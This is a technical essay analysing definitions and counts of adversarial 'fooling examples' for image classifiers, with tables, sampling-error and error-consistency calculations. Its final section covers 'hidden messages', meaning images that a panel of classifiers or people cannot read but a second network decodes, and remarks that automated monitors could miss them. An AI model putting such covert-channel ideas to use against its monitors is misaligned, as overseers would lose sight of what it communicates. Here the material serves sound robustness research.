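The last omission is a "none of these" answer. $S_c$ contains only members who give a label from *Y*, so a person who declines to answer still counts towards *N* but not towards the majority. Suppose five people look at a picture of static and all say that it shows nothing. Then $S_c$ is empty and the picture is not a fooling example, whereas under Zhang and colleagues' definition such a picture is the standard case.

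Nikolaidis and colleagues avoid the problem if everyone has to pick one of the ten labels, as the definition assumes. If a researcher added "none of these" to *Y*, however, every refusal would count as a disagreement, because a ten-class network never gives that answer. The share of images of static counted as fooling examples could then rise from 0% to 100%, even though people saw the same images.

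Another option is to let the judge give an answer that the classifier can't, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) does in its definition of adversarial examples for two classes. The classifier's labels are −1 and 1, but the ground truth, which stands for how a person would classify the input, can also be 0, for "nonrelevant". An altered image is an adversarial example only if it and the original belong to the same class and that class isn't 0, which rules out static.

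### The same inputs under each definition

Five invented inputs show where the definitions differ. Two panels, one of other networks and one of people, classify each input, and *h* is highly confident on all five.

- **Altered lion:** a photograph of a lion with a change too small to notice. *h* labels it an ostrich, while the other networks and the people say lion.
- **Transferring lion:** the same, except that the other networks also say ostrich.
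- **Meerkat noise:** an image of static that all the networks label a meerkat. People find it unrecognisable, and most choose some other animal if they have to pick from the list.
- **Frog that *h* misses:** an unaltered photograph of a frog. *h* says bird and both panels say frog.
- **Frog that the panels miss:** a small, blurred but unaltered photograph of a frog. *h* says frog, and most members of both panels say bird.

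| Definition | Altered lion | Transferring lion | Meerkat noise | Frog that *h* misses | Frog that the panels miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error by *h* | Yes | Yes | No true class | Yes | No |
| Adversarial example, Szegedy and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Adversarial example, Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Fooling image, Nguyen and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No |
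| Fooling example, Zhang and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fooling example, Kardan and Stanley | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fooling example for the network panel | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fooling example for the panel of people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The reference classifier *h* can be wrong without a majority disagreeing with it. It misclassifies the transferring lion, but the other networks make the same mistake, so the image isn't a fooling example for them. A majority can also disagree with *h* when *h* is right, as with the blurred frog, which the panels misclassify.

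If *h* correctly classifies a photograph whose class is known, the photograph is a fooling example exactly when more than half of the panel is wrong. If *h* is wrong, the photograph is a fooling example unless at least half of the panel makes the same mistake. A fooling count on real photographs therefore combines mistakes by *h* and by the panel.

In the preprint's conclusion, Nikolaidis and colleagues misleadingly describe a fooling example as an input that most of the panel "mis-classified". That fits the blurred frog, but not the altered lion or the frog that *h* misses, because the panels classify those correctly. The description makes sense only if the reference classifier's label is correct by definition.

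Whether the meerkat noise is a fooling example depends on the panel. It transfers completely, with the same label on every network, so it can't be a fooling example for any panel of those networks. It is one for the people, provided they have to choose a label. Transfer in the weaker sense doesn't stop an input from being a fooling example. If the altered lion had also misled the other networks, but into calling it a sofa, a teapot and a bus, it would still be a fooling example for them, because none of them labelled it an ostrich.

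All five inputs are fooling examples for the people, including two unaltered photographs on which the mistakes run in opposite directions. Other researchers have separated such cases. *MagNet* (2017) requires that an attacker made an adversarial example artificially, which excludes both frogs. The paper's reasons are that a natural mistake is an ordinary test error, and that finding such mistakes by brute force would require people to label a huge number of images. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) includes the frog that *h* misses, because it counts a change of zero as an adversarial perturbation when the classifier is already wrong about the input.

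### Panel size and near-identical members

"More than half" works differently for odd and even panels because a tie doesn't count as disagreement. In a panel of two, both members have to reject the label. A panel of four needs three rejections, the same number as a panel of five. The table shows the share of inputs that would be fooling examples if each member independently rejected *h*'s label with a probability of 30% or 70%.

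| Panel size | Each member rejects 30% | Each member rejects 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 8.4% | 65.2% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 83.7% |

Adding a second member cuts the count from 30% to 9%, although the new member is as likely to disagree as the first. A third raises it to 21.6%. This is a problem for the 2019 experiment, which had a panel of two networks and a panel of five people. If people and networks rejected labels equally often, at 70%, the fooling count would still be 83.7% for the people and 49% for the networks. An odd number of members on each panel would have avoided ties, and panels of equal size would have made the two counts easier to compare.

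Real panel members don't vote independently. In the extreme case, all five networks reject the same inputs, so the panel is equivalent to a single voter. Its fooling count then equals each network's rejection rate, 30% or 70%, however many networks it has. Compared with five independent voters, this nearly doubles the count when the rate is 30% and lowers it when the rate is 70%.

If *S* is filled with near-copies of the reference classifier *h*, hardly any input is a fooling example, because the copies agree with *h* almost everywhere, including where it is wrong. Requiring $h \notin S$ doesn't prevent this, because it excludes only *h* itself, and a network with one slightly different weight counts as a different classifier. The competence threshold doesn't prevent it either, since near-copies of a good network are also good.

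Networks of the same design trained from different random weights fall in between. Nguyen and colleagues' twin ImageNet networks agreed on evolved images about three times as often as AlexNet and GoogLeNet did. A panel of twins would therefore have a much lower fooling count than a panel of different designs. Definition 4.1 doesn't specify how varied the panel must be, so a fooling count is hard to interpret unless the researcher also describes the panel's members.

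### Relative and absolute standards

The best argument for defining fooling examples relative to other classifiers is that manufactured images, such as the green and brown picture, have no true class, so *h*'s label cannot be checked against one.

The usual tests for adversarial examples don't solve this. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three that are in common use. If *x* is the original input, *x′* the altered one and *c* the true class, an alteration succeeds when

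- the prediction changes, $f(x') \neq f(x)$,
- the prediction differs from the original's true class, $f(x') \neq c(x)$, or
- the prediction differs from the altered input's own true class, $f(x') \neq c(x')$.

The same paper notes that researchers usually can't measure the last of these because nobody has labelled the altered inputs. This rarely matters for small changes to photographs. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out that the first and last tests give the same result if people see no difference between the original and altered images and the classifier was right about the original.

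None of this applies to an image that a search has made from noise. Both tests that use a true class fail because the image doesn't have one. The prediction probably did change during the search, but only because the search was designed to change it. However, a researcher can always show the image to a panel and collect labels.

The relative standard also suits Nikolaidis and colleagues' goal. They hoped to train new classifiers on images that outsiders couldn't read, so they needed to know whether a panel could recover the reference classifier's decision. For that question, *h*'s label is correct by stipulation, whether or not the image shows a frog.

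The number of fooling examples is not a reliable measure of a classifier's error, because the majority can be wrong. Suppose a reference classifier makes no mistakes and is compared with a panel of three, each wrong on 10% of a set of photographs. If the members' errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 2.8% of the photographs, all of which count as fooling examples. If all three make their mistakes on the same photographs, the figure is 10%. If every mistake is shared by exactly two members, it is 15%, so the majority can be wrong more often than any single member. The reference classifier is equally accurate in all three cases, and its fooling count depends entirely on how the panel's errors overlap.

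If the panel has only one classifier, the definition reduces to $h(x) \neq h_1(x)$. This condition is symmetric in the two classifiers, so it can't indicate which of them is wrong.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argues that adversarial examples depart from "some absolute standard of correct behavior", not from what people perceive. Human labels may be the best available approximation of that standard in object recognition, but "human perception is not the definition of truth". He also prefers to define adversarial examples by the attacker's intention, because if success were part of the definition, the error rate on them would always be 100%. Definition 4.1 defines fooling examples by their result, so the only informative figure is their share of some larger set of inputs, and that set has to be stated.

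Goodfellow's position can be applied to static more easily than it may seem, because correct behaviour doesn't have to mean giving the true class. His earlier work counted high confidence on rubbish inputs as an error, and Zhang and colleagues made "unrecognisable" the true answer. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* puts some inputs outside the domain on which the classifier has to predict anything, so no label for them can be adversarial. These standards differ on whether labelling static as a frog is a mistake, but none of them requires a vote among classifiers. The lack of a true class is therefore a good reason to be careful with the word "misclassified", but it doesn't rule out absolute standards.

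Absolute standards often rest on a kind of vote too. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) refers to an "oracle", which can be any decision process that generates the task's ground-truth labels. In *MagNet*, the ground-truth classifier represents "human's prevailing judgment". With a large panel of people, majority disagreement comes close to error in this sense. The two can still differ, because a panel can reject "frog" by four votes to one but split over bird, deer and ship, leaving no prevailing label. The strict reading of $S_c$ would remove this difference, because it requires more than half of the people to agree on the alternative.

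Of the two kinds of standard, the relative one is better for testing whether a given group can guess what a classifier decided. The panel's vote is at most evidence of whether the classifier was right, and the strength of that evidence depends on the panel.

### Later use of the definition

The Oslo group dropped the definition in *Learning Realistic Patterns from Visually Unrealistic Stimuli* (Nikolaidis, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2020), which developed the same method for training classifiers on manufactured data, with more medical recordings and a larger team. The paper doesn't use the term "fooling example" or cite the 2019 preprint. It still addresses the underlying question, but reports a separate agreement rate for each classifier. Four programs labelled 10,000 manufactured MNIST digits, and three people labelled 100 of them.

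| Who labels the digits | Accuracy on real digits | Agreement with the reference classifier on manufactured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network of the same design | 99.20% | 79.39% |
| Network without convolutions | 97.69% | 38.84% |
| Random forest | 96.69% | 28.85% |
| Support vector machine | 93.91% | 26.78% |
| Three people | 97.00% | 17.30% |

These rates limit the number of fooling examples but don't determine it, because the number also depends on whether the panel members disagree about the same images. With a panel of the support vector machine, the forest and the network without convolutions, an image is a fooling example unless at least two of the three agree with the reference classifier. Their agreement rates add up to 94.47%, so at least two can agree with it on at most 47.2% of the images, and at least 52.8% are fooling examples. The same calculation gives at least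 74% for the three people. If the convolutional network is the only panel member, the share of fooling examples equals its disagreement rate, 20.6%.

All of these judges would pass a competence threshold of 0.9. Yet the fooling count is 20.6% for one qualified panel and at least 74% for another, on images from the same manufactured set and with the same reference classifier. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute the differences in agreement to inductive bias, the built-in assumptions that a type of classifier uses to generalise from its training data. The network with the same design as the reference classifier also has the same assumptions.

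Nobody else appears to have adopted the panel definition. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own definition in 2023, and Gupta and colleagues treat fooling as involving one classifier at a time. For each pairing of a search method with a classifier, Gupta and colleagues report the average confidence over 1,000 target classes and the share of pixels that the search changed. The 2019 counts seem to be the only published fooling counts that use the panel definition.

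## Counting fooling examples on CIFAR-10

To get a number out of their definition, Nikolaidis and colleagues took a set of images and worked out what percentage of them were fooling examples. For a set *D*, a reference classifier *h* and a panel *S* with *N* members, this fooling count is

$$F_S(D) = \frac{100}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \left|\{h_i \in S : h_i(x) \neq h(x)\}\right| > \frac{N}{2} \,\right]$$

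The square bracket equals 1 if more than half of the panel disagrees with *h*'s label for the image *x*, and 0 otherwise. The formula follows the loose reading, so the members that disagree with *h* needn't agree on a different label. The 2019 experiment used one reference classifier, two panels and three sets of images.

### Two panels and three sets of images

The reference network has six convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and labels 86.72% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. One panel consists of two larger networks trained on the same photographs as the reference network. CNN2 has ten convolutional layers and, like the reference network, uses ELUs, a smoother variant of the ReLU. CNN3 has ten convolutional and three fully connected layers, uses ReLUs, and was trained without the rotated, flipped and shifted copies of the photographs used to train the other networks.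 The other panel consists of five people, who first looked at some sample images to get used to them.

For comparison, the panel of networks labelled all 10,000 real photographs in the test set, and the panel of people labelled a random 100. Both panels then labelled 100 visualisations, ten for each class, to which the reference network gave the intended label with at least 99% confidence.

A second set of 100 visualisations had to meet a further demand. While the search raised the score of a class, it also pushed the image away from real photographs of that class, as measured in the layer just before the output. The extra term in the search is

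$$\text{Loss}_2 = -\sum_{n} \left\| h_{L-1}(x_n) - h_{L-1}(G(z)) \right\|_2$$

Here $x_n$ is a real photograph of the class, $G(z)$ is the generator's image, and $h_{L-1}$ gives the values in the reference network's second-to-last layer. Minimising this loss maximises the distances. The search alternated between the two goals, using a third to a fifth of the learning rate for the second. The result should be an image that the network confidently classifies as a frog, but based on different features from those it uses for photographs of frogs.

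| Panel member | Accuracy on real photographs | Agreement with *h*, first set | Agreement with *h*, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN2 | 90.65% | 75% | 51% |
| CNN3 | 88.25% | 69% | 67% |
| Person 1 | 86% | 26% | 12% |
| Person 2 | 93% | 40% | 29% |
| Person 3 | 84% | 16% | 18% |
| Person 4 | 89% | 20% | 27% |
| Person 5 | 91% | 39% | 24% |

The fooling counts that go with these rates are:

| Panel | Real photographs | First set | Second set |
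|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 8.4% | 11% | 21% |
| Five people | 9% | 81% | 89% |

The two panels are almost level on photographs and very far apart on visualisations. That contrast is the main result of the experiment.

For the networks on the second set, the preprint gives 21% in its results table but 18% in its conclusion. The agreement rates are consistent with both figures, because they allow any joint disagreement from 0% to 33%. The table is probably more reliable, since the conclusion also misstates which set had the extra term.

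The accuracy column measures agreement with the true labels, not with *h*. Nikolaidis and colleagues write that performance "drops" from the photographs to the visualisations, but for CNN2 this compares 90.65% agreement with the true labels to 75% agreement with *h*. The tables don't give CNN2's agreement with *h* on photographs, but other figures put bounds on it. CNN2 and *h* are both right on at least 77.4% of the photographs, and they disagree on at least 8.4%, since a fooling example for a panel of two requires both members to disagree with *h*. CNN2 therefore agreed with *h* on between 77.4% and 91.6% of the photographs, so the drop in agreement was between 2 and 17 percentage points.

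### What a majority means for two and for five

In a panel of two, a majority means both members. In the first set, CNN2 disagreed with *h* on 25 images and CNN3 on 31, but both disagreed with it on only 11. At least one disagreed on 25 + 31 − 11 = 45 images, so if one dissenter were enough, the same labels would give a count of 45% instead of 11%. On the second set, the count would be 61% instead of 21%.

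The people's panel needs three dissenters out of five, which is much easier to reach when each member rejects most of the images. Some of the gap between 11% and 81% must therefore come from panel size. To estimate how much, suppose the panel had been two of the five people. If their answers were independent, the chance that both reject an image would be the product of their rejection rates. For persons 1 and 2, that is 0.74 × 0.60, or about 44%. The average over all ten pairs is 51%.

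People's answers probably aren't independent, because some pictures are easier to read than others. But the published figures limit the result even without assuming independence. The five people rejected *h*'s label 359 times on the first set. At least three of them rejected it on 81 images, and at most two did on the other 19. When *k* people reject the label on an image, *k*(*k* − 1)/2 of the ten possible pairs reject it jointly. The number of joint rejections is lowest when the 359 rejections are spread as evenly as possible, with two on 19 images, three on 3 images and four on 78. This gives 19 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 78 × 6 = 496 joint rejections out of a possible 1,000. The least even spread gives the highest possible number, 649. So the average pair of people would have had a fooling count between 50% and 65%.

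Five networks that each reject 28% of the images, the average rate for CNN2 and CNN3, would have a count of about 14% if their answers were independent.

| Panel size | Networks, first set | People, first set |
|---|---|---|
| One (average member) | 28% | 72% |
| Two | 11% | 50% to 65% |
| Five | about 14%, if independent | 81% |

Panel size explains 16 to 31 of the 70 points between the published counts if one cuts the panel of people to two, but only about 3 points if one enlarges the panel of networks to match the people's. These estimates differ because adding members pushes the count towards 100% when most members reject the label and towards 0% when most accept it. With either adjustment, the people had far more trouble than the networks in giving the reference network's label.

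A separately trained network with the same design as the reference network, included in neither panel, agreed with it on 89% of the first set and 75% of the second. A panel containing only this copy would have given counts of 11% and 25%, close to those of the two larger networks together. The counts are close only because the panels differ in size, since each of the larger networks disagreed with *h* more than twice as often as the copy did on the first set.

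### What guessing would score

Whether a fooling count of 81% indicates near-total failure depends on what a panel guessing at random would get. Two people who each pick one of ten labels at random both miss *h*'s label on 81% of the images, and the panel of five random guessers described earlier has a count of 99.1%.

Five people guessing would be expected to score 99.1%, so the people who scored 81% on the first set were not guessing, although 81% is also the score for two guessers. On 19 of the 100 images, three or more people gave the reference network's label, whereas guessing would have produced about one such image. Even on the second set, there were 11 such images.

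Individual rates follow the same pattern but vary more. Because each set has ten images per class, a person who ignores the pictures should match *h* on 10% of them, even by giving the same answer every time. Persons 2 and 5 matched it on about 40% of the first set. Person 3's 16% is only slightly better than guessing, which would reach 16% or more about one time in 25. Person 1's 12% on the second set is consistent with guessing.

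The people also tended to match *h* on the same images, though the evidence for this is weak. Three or more people matched *h* on 19 images in the first set, compared with about 13 expected if they had answered independently at their own rates. One possible reason is that some of the visualisations looked like their class.

### Sampling error with 100 images

If a search produces fooling examples at a true rate *p*, the count in a sample of *n* images varies around that rate with a standard error of

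$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a count of 11% in 100 images is about 3 percentage points. A difference between two counts has a larger error because both counts vary. The networks' rise from 11% to 21% has a standard error of 5.2 points. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur in about 5.4% of repetitions, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance. For the people's rise from 81% to 89%, the corresponding share of repetitions is about 11%.

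So the counts alone don't establish whether pushing images away from real features made them harder for either panel. If the true rates equal the observed ones, a repeat experiment would need roughly 210 images per set to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise for the networks, and about 310 for the people. If the 18% given in the conclusion were the correct figure, the evidence for the networks would be even weaker.

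The individual rates are more informative than the majority vote. CNN2's agreement with *h* fell from 75% to 51%, far more than sampling error would explain, while CNN3's went from 69% to 67%. A count that requires both members to disagree hides most of CNN2's drop, because CNN3 still matched *h* on many of the images that CNN2 now missed. Agreement also fell for the copy of the reference network, from 89% to 75%. The two networks with large drops share the reference network's type of unit and training with altered copies, and CNN3 shares neither. This might explain the difference, but it is only a guess with one network of each kind.

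Three people agreed with *h* less often on the second set, while persons 3 and 4 agreed more often. Nikolaidis and colleagues say that performance dropped for all members on the visualisations, "especially" on the second set, but for persons 3 and 4 the drop was smaller on that set.

The figure for the people rose from 9% on photographs to 81%, an increase too large to reasonably attribute to chance. The figure for the networks rose from 8.4% on 10,000 photographs to 11% on the first set, a difference smaller than the standard error of the second figure. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that the first set was more of a problem for the network panel than ordinary photographs were, although the second set clearly was.

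All these calculations treat the 100 images as independent draws. If several came from the same run of the generator, they would resemble each other and the real uncertainty would be greater. The calculations also account only for uncertainty from the choice of images. The experiment had one reference network, one pair of panel networks and one group of five people, and a second reference network with different starting weights could have shifted every count. The limit of 100 images made sense for the people, who had to look at each one, but the networks could have labelled many thousands, as they did for the photographs.

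### Mistakes in the count on real photographs

The network panel's count of 8.4% on real photographs includes both mistakes by *h* and mistakes by the panel. The three accuracies give some idea of how much each contributes.

The reference network is wrong on 13.28% of the test photographs, CNN2 on 9.35% and CNN3 on 11.75%. Let *a* be the percentage of photographs that *h* gets right and both panel networks get wrong. The rest of the count, 8.4 − *a*, then consists of photographs that *h* gets wrong and on which neither panel network repeats its wrong label. On *h*'s remaining mistakes, which cover 13.28 − (8.4 − *a*) = 4.88 + *a* percent of the photographs, at least one panel network must make the same mistake. After the *a* percent on which both are wrong, the two networks have only (9.35 − *a*) + (11.75 − *a*) = 21.1 − 2*a* percent of errors left for this purpose. Therefore

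$$4.88 + a \leq 21.1 - 2a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a \leq 5.4$$

At least 3.0 of the 8.4 points, more than a third, come from photographs that the reference network mislabelled. The true share could be as high as 100%.

For the human classifiers, *h*'s own mistakes probably account for most of the 9%. If people's errors were independent, three or more of them would be wrong on the same photograph only about 1% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because a blurred picture can mislead several people at once.

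The disagreements behind the rise from 9% to 81% therefore have different causes. A better reference network would lower the count on photographs by making fewer mistakes, but visualisations have no true class for it to get wrong. The photographs are still a useful baseline because they show how often the panel and *h* normally disagree.

### Error consistency

The table of panel sizes shows that it matters a lot whether panel members reject the same images or different ones. Two members can reject some of the same images by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure called error consistency that subtracts the overlap expected by chance. They wanted to test whether people and networks make mistakes on the same images, which equal accuracies can't show.

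The method records only whether each classifier was right or wrong on each image. The observed overlap $c_{obs}$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong. If two classifiers with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ made their errors independently, the expected overlap would be

$$c_{exp} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

The first product is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two independent observers with 95% accuracy overlap on 90.5% of images, so the raw overlap mostly restates how accurate they are. Error consistency is the observed excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, a formula known as Cohen's kappa:

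$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

A κ of 1 means that two classifiers err on exactly the same images, 0 means that their errors overlap as often as chance predicts, and a negative value means that they overlap less often than that.

The published figures for CNN2 and CNN3 on the first set are enough for a worked example. A visualisation has no true class, so we have to count a classifier as correct when its label matches *h*'s. This goes beyond what Geirhos and colleagues did, but it is consistent with the role of *h*'s label in the panel definition.

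| | CNN3 matches *h* | CNN3 rejects *h*'s label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN2 matches *h* | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| CNN2 rejects *h*'s label | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The observed overlap is (55 + 11)/100 = 0.66. The expected overlap is 0.75 × 0.69 + 0.25 × 0.31 = 0.595. So κ = (0.66 − 0.595)/(1 − 0.595) = 0.065/0.405 = 0.16. The two networks both failed to match *h* on 11 images, slightly more than the 7.75 expected by chance. A standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for κ of about −0.04 to 0.36, so their misses may have been independent. The pair's count was so low because CNN2 and CNN3, which each missed at least a quarter of the images, mostly missed different ones.

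For the second set, κ is 0.19 with the table's fooling count of 21% and 0.07 with the conclusion's 18%. An error of three images barely changes the fooling count but more than halves κ, the estimate of how closely the two networks' failures coincide.

The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested were much more alike. In one experiment, ten people and a range of ImageNet networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which have quite different designs, had a κ of 0.711 with each other. The average κ was 0.331 between pairs of people and about 0.07 between people and either network. CORnet-S was at the time a leading model of the primate visual system, yet its errors resembled ResNet-50's far more than a person's. If the networks on a panel are as consistent with each other as these two, adding more of them provides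 little independent evidence.

### What error consistency can and can't correct

Error consistency (κ) between *h* and each panel member can't replace a fooling count on visualisations. *h* always matches its own label, so its accuracy is 100%, and Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that κ is 0 whenever exactly one of the two classifiers is perfect. κ can still be used to compare panel members with each other on these images.

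Cohen's kappa in its original form does work, because it compares the labels themselves instead of right and wrong answers. *h* gives each of the ten labels to ten images in each set, so the expected agreement with any panel member is 10%, whichever labels that member prefers. The formula becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - 0.10}{0.90}$$

For the first set, it gives 0.72 for CNN2, 0.66 for CNN3 and 0.20 for the average person. For the second set, the values are 0.46, 0.63 and 0.13.

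Klein and colleagues interpret κ by imagining a classifier that copies another's answer with some fixed probability and otherwise answers independently. If the copied classifier uses all its labels equally often, κ equals the copying probability. On the first set, the average person did as well as someone who copied the reference network's label for one image in five and answered the rest without looking. CNN2 did as well as someone who copied nearly three in four. Unlike the fooling count, these values don't depend on the size of the panel.

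The copying model describes the scores but not how people arrived at them. People may have recognised a fifth of the images clearly, or had a faint idea about many of them.

Error consistency is also limited where a true class exists, because two classifiers that differ a lot in accuracy can't have a high κ. If one matches the accepted answer on 75% of images and the other on 28%, their κ is at most 0.23, which they reach when the weaker one succeeds only where the stronger one does. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low consistency that Geirhos and colleagues found between people and networks. Newer models do somewhat better. *LAION-C* (2025) reports κ between 0.15 and 0.45 for the vision models it compared with people, on a different set of distorted images.

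Small samples are also a serious problem. Klein and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in κ by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw images from the sample with replacement, recompute κ each time and take the central 95% of the results. In their simulations with a true κ of 0.5, this interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images. They recommend at least 1,000 images per classifier and accuracies of around 75%, and advise against accuracies above 90%. When they added intervals to a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people, the results still supported the conclusion that people resemble each other more than networks resemble people, but no longer supported many of the differences between individual networks.

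By these standards, the Oslo experiment is too small for a useful analysis of error consistency. It used 100 images per set, a tenth of the recommended number, and two of the five people scored above 90% on the photographs.

A different weakness recalls the two readings of the panel definition. Error consistency treats two wrong answers as an overlap even if the answers differ. Two classifiers that are always wrong, one saying "bird" and the other "ship", have perfect overlap. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, count this as disagreement instead. Their measure, CAPA, can also use the probabilities that a model gives to each option, but it works with plain labels. For two classifiers choosing among ten labels, its chance term is

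$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{9}$$

Dividing by nine accounts for the chance that two wrong answers, each picked at random from the nine wrong labels, are the same. For CNN2 and CNN3 on the first set, the agreement expected by chance is 0.526. Their observed agreement was 0.55 if they chose different labels on all 11 joint rejections and 0.66 if they chose the same label on each. CAPA is therefore between 0.05 and 0.28. A more precise value would require the individual labels, which the experimenters did not release. With those labels, one could also compute the fooling count on the strict reading.

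Goel and colleagues developed the measure for language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A panel of the strongest models may therefore provide less independent evidence than its size suggests.

Averaging avoids the majority rule, so an image that two people out of five can identify counts differently from one that nobody can, whereas the fooling count treats both as complete failures. *More Accurate, Less Human* compares two ways of scoring a model against a panel of ten people. One computes κ with each person separately and averages the results, and the other uses the share of the panel that got each image right. Across 45 models, the two results never differed by more than 0.013.

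### No total number of fooling examples

The preprint's conclusion describes its measure as "the fraction of points in the feature space" that are fooling examples. The experiment measured only the fraction within three sets of images. The fraction for the whole space is undefined without a choice of how to weight its points.

A simple tally would fail badly, because Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU network nearly certain of some class. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex pieces, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a piece stays inside it. A ray from zero through the input therefore can't return to a piece it has left, so the scaled input eventually enters a piece that it never leaves.

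Suppose the reference classifier *h* and all the panel members are networks of this kind. Along almost every ray, each network's label stops changing beyond some point. If more than half of the panel's final labels differ from *h*'s, every input far enough along that ray is a fooling example, and *h*'s confidence approaches 1. A single such ray therefore contains infinitely many fooling examples, even if we count only those on which *h* is highly confident.

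The inputs don't have to be very large. Hein and colleagues had to scale random noise by a median factor of 1.5 to reach 99.9% confidence on their MNIST network, and 8.1 on their CIFAR-10 network. Training the CIFAR-10 network to avoid confident answers near noise raised its factor to 45.3 and cut the share of images that kept more than 95% confidence within the legal pixel range from 99.9% to 3.4%. Training can therefore make such inputs much rarer among legal images, but the theorem still holds for the unbounded space.

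The theorem doesn't cover the Oslo reference network. Its ELUs follow a curve for negative inputs, so the network's scores aren't piecewise linear. ELUs flatten out for large negative inputs, so the network probably behaves similarly far from zero, but the proof doesn't establish this. CNN3 uses ReLUs, so it has the structure the theorem requires.

The number of possible image files is finite but too large to check one by one. At 32 by 32 pixels, there are about 10^7,398 possible colour images. If only one in 10^100 were a fooling example, there would still be about 10^7,298 of them. A researcher can therefore only draw a sample and report the percentage that are fooling examples.

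The percentage then depends on how the sample was drawn. Sampling uniformly from all possible images produces almost nothing but static. The count would depend largely on whether the panel happened to favour the same class for static as the reference network, and we would learn little about images people are likely to use.

Nikolaidis and colleagues sampled from the output of their own search, which doesn't cover the high-confidence regions evenly. They report that when they restarted the generator 1,000 times with new random weights, the reference network gave its first image the same label every time, so the starting points all lay in one small part of the space. To spread out the starting points, they moved the generator towards or away from randomly chosen classes for a random number of steps before searching for the intended class. The 11% and 81% are rates for the images this procedure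 reached, and a search with different starting points could have found frog images that people recognise more or less often.

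## Hidden messages and learning from unreadable images

Nikolaidis and colleagues call an image a hidden message if most classifiers in a panel disagree with *h*'s label for it but a classifier outside the panel gives the same label as *h*. They also tested whether new classifiers could learn a task from manufactured images alone, which is a more direct way to assess how much information the images contain.

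### Agreement outside the panel

Definition 4.2 adds a second classifier, $h_s$, which like *h* can't be on the panel. An input $x_s$ is a hidden message for *S* if

$$h(x_s) = h_s(x_s) = l \quad \text{and} \quad |S_h| > \frac{N}{2}, \qquad \text{where } S_h = \{h_i \in S \mid h_i(x_s) = c \neq l,\ c \in Y\}$$

Removing $h_s$ from this definition gives the definition of a fooling example, so every hidden message is also a fooling example. A fooling example may not be a hidden message, because $h_s$ may disagree with *h*. For example, the green and brown picture is a hidden message for the five people if a second network also labels it a frog, but only a fooling example if that network labels it a bird.

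A hidden message doesn't have to be intentional. A photograph of a frog is one if *h* and $h_s$ both mistake it for a ship and most of the panel doesn't. The competence threshold doesn't apply to $h_s$. An $h_s$ that guessed at random among ten labels would match *h* on about a tenth of the fooling examples, so a few hidden messages are no evidence of a shared code. In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020) altered digits so that networks differing only in their random starting weights gave different labels chosen in advance. Automated monitors could therefore, in principle, miss what other classifiers pick up.

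For the CIFAR-10 counts, $h_s$ was the separately trained copy of the reference network, which labels 88.6% of the test photographs correctly. Each cell below gives the percentage of images that were hidden messages, then the percentage that were fooling examples.

| Panel | Real photographs | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks | 2.4 of 8.4 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 21 |
| Five people | 5 of 9 | 74 of 81 | 67 of 89 |

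On the first set, the copy gave *h*'s label to 82% of the images that fooled the network panel, 91% of those that fooled the people, and 89% of the whole set. If the copy's answers were unrelated to the people's, we'd expect 0.89 × 81, or about 72 hidden messages, on the first set and 0.75 × 89, or about 67, on the second. Nikolaidis and colleagues found 74 and 67. As far as 100 images can show, the human vote was unrelated to whether the copy agreed with *h*.

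For the network panel, the same calculation predicts about 10% and 16% hidden messages, compared with 9% and 11% in the table. The shortfall on the second set suggests that the copy tended to miss the same images as the panel. But the preprint's conclusion gives 14% hidden messages instead of 11%, along with the lower figure of 18% fooling examples. With the conclusion's figures, the calculation predicts 13.5%, so there is no shortfall.

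On real photographs, the copy agreed with *h* on at least 75% of the whole test set, because the two networks together mislabelled less than 25% of it, but on only 29% of the photographs that fooled the network panel. Many fooling examples among photographs were therefore specific to one network, whereas on the visualisations another network of the same design would usually give the same label as *h*.

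### Training classifiers on the visualisations

A hidden message shows that one existing classifier agrees with *h*. To test whether the images could train a new classifier, Nikolaidis and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST as the teacher. They repeated their generator search, each time with new random weights and a confidence threshold of 0.99, until they had 60,000 images with the teacher's labels. They trained each student on these images alone and tested it on real digits.

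The table compares each student with the same type of classifier trained on real digits. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Student | Trained on real digits | Trained on visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| Same design as the teacher | 99.30% | 95.51% |
| Larger convolutional network | 99.42% | 94.53% |
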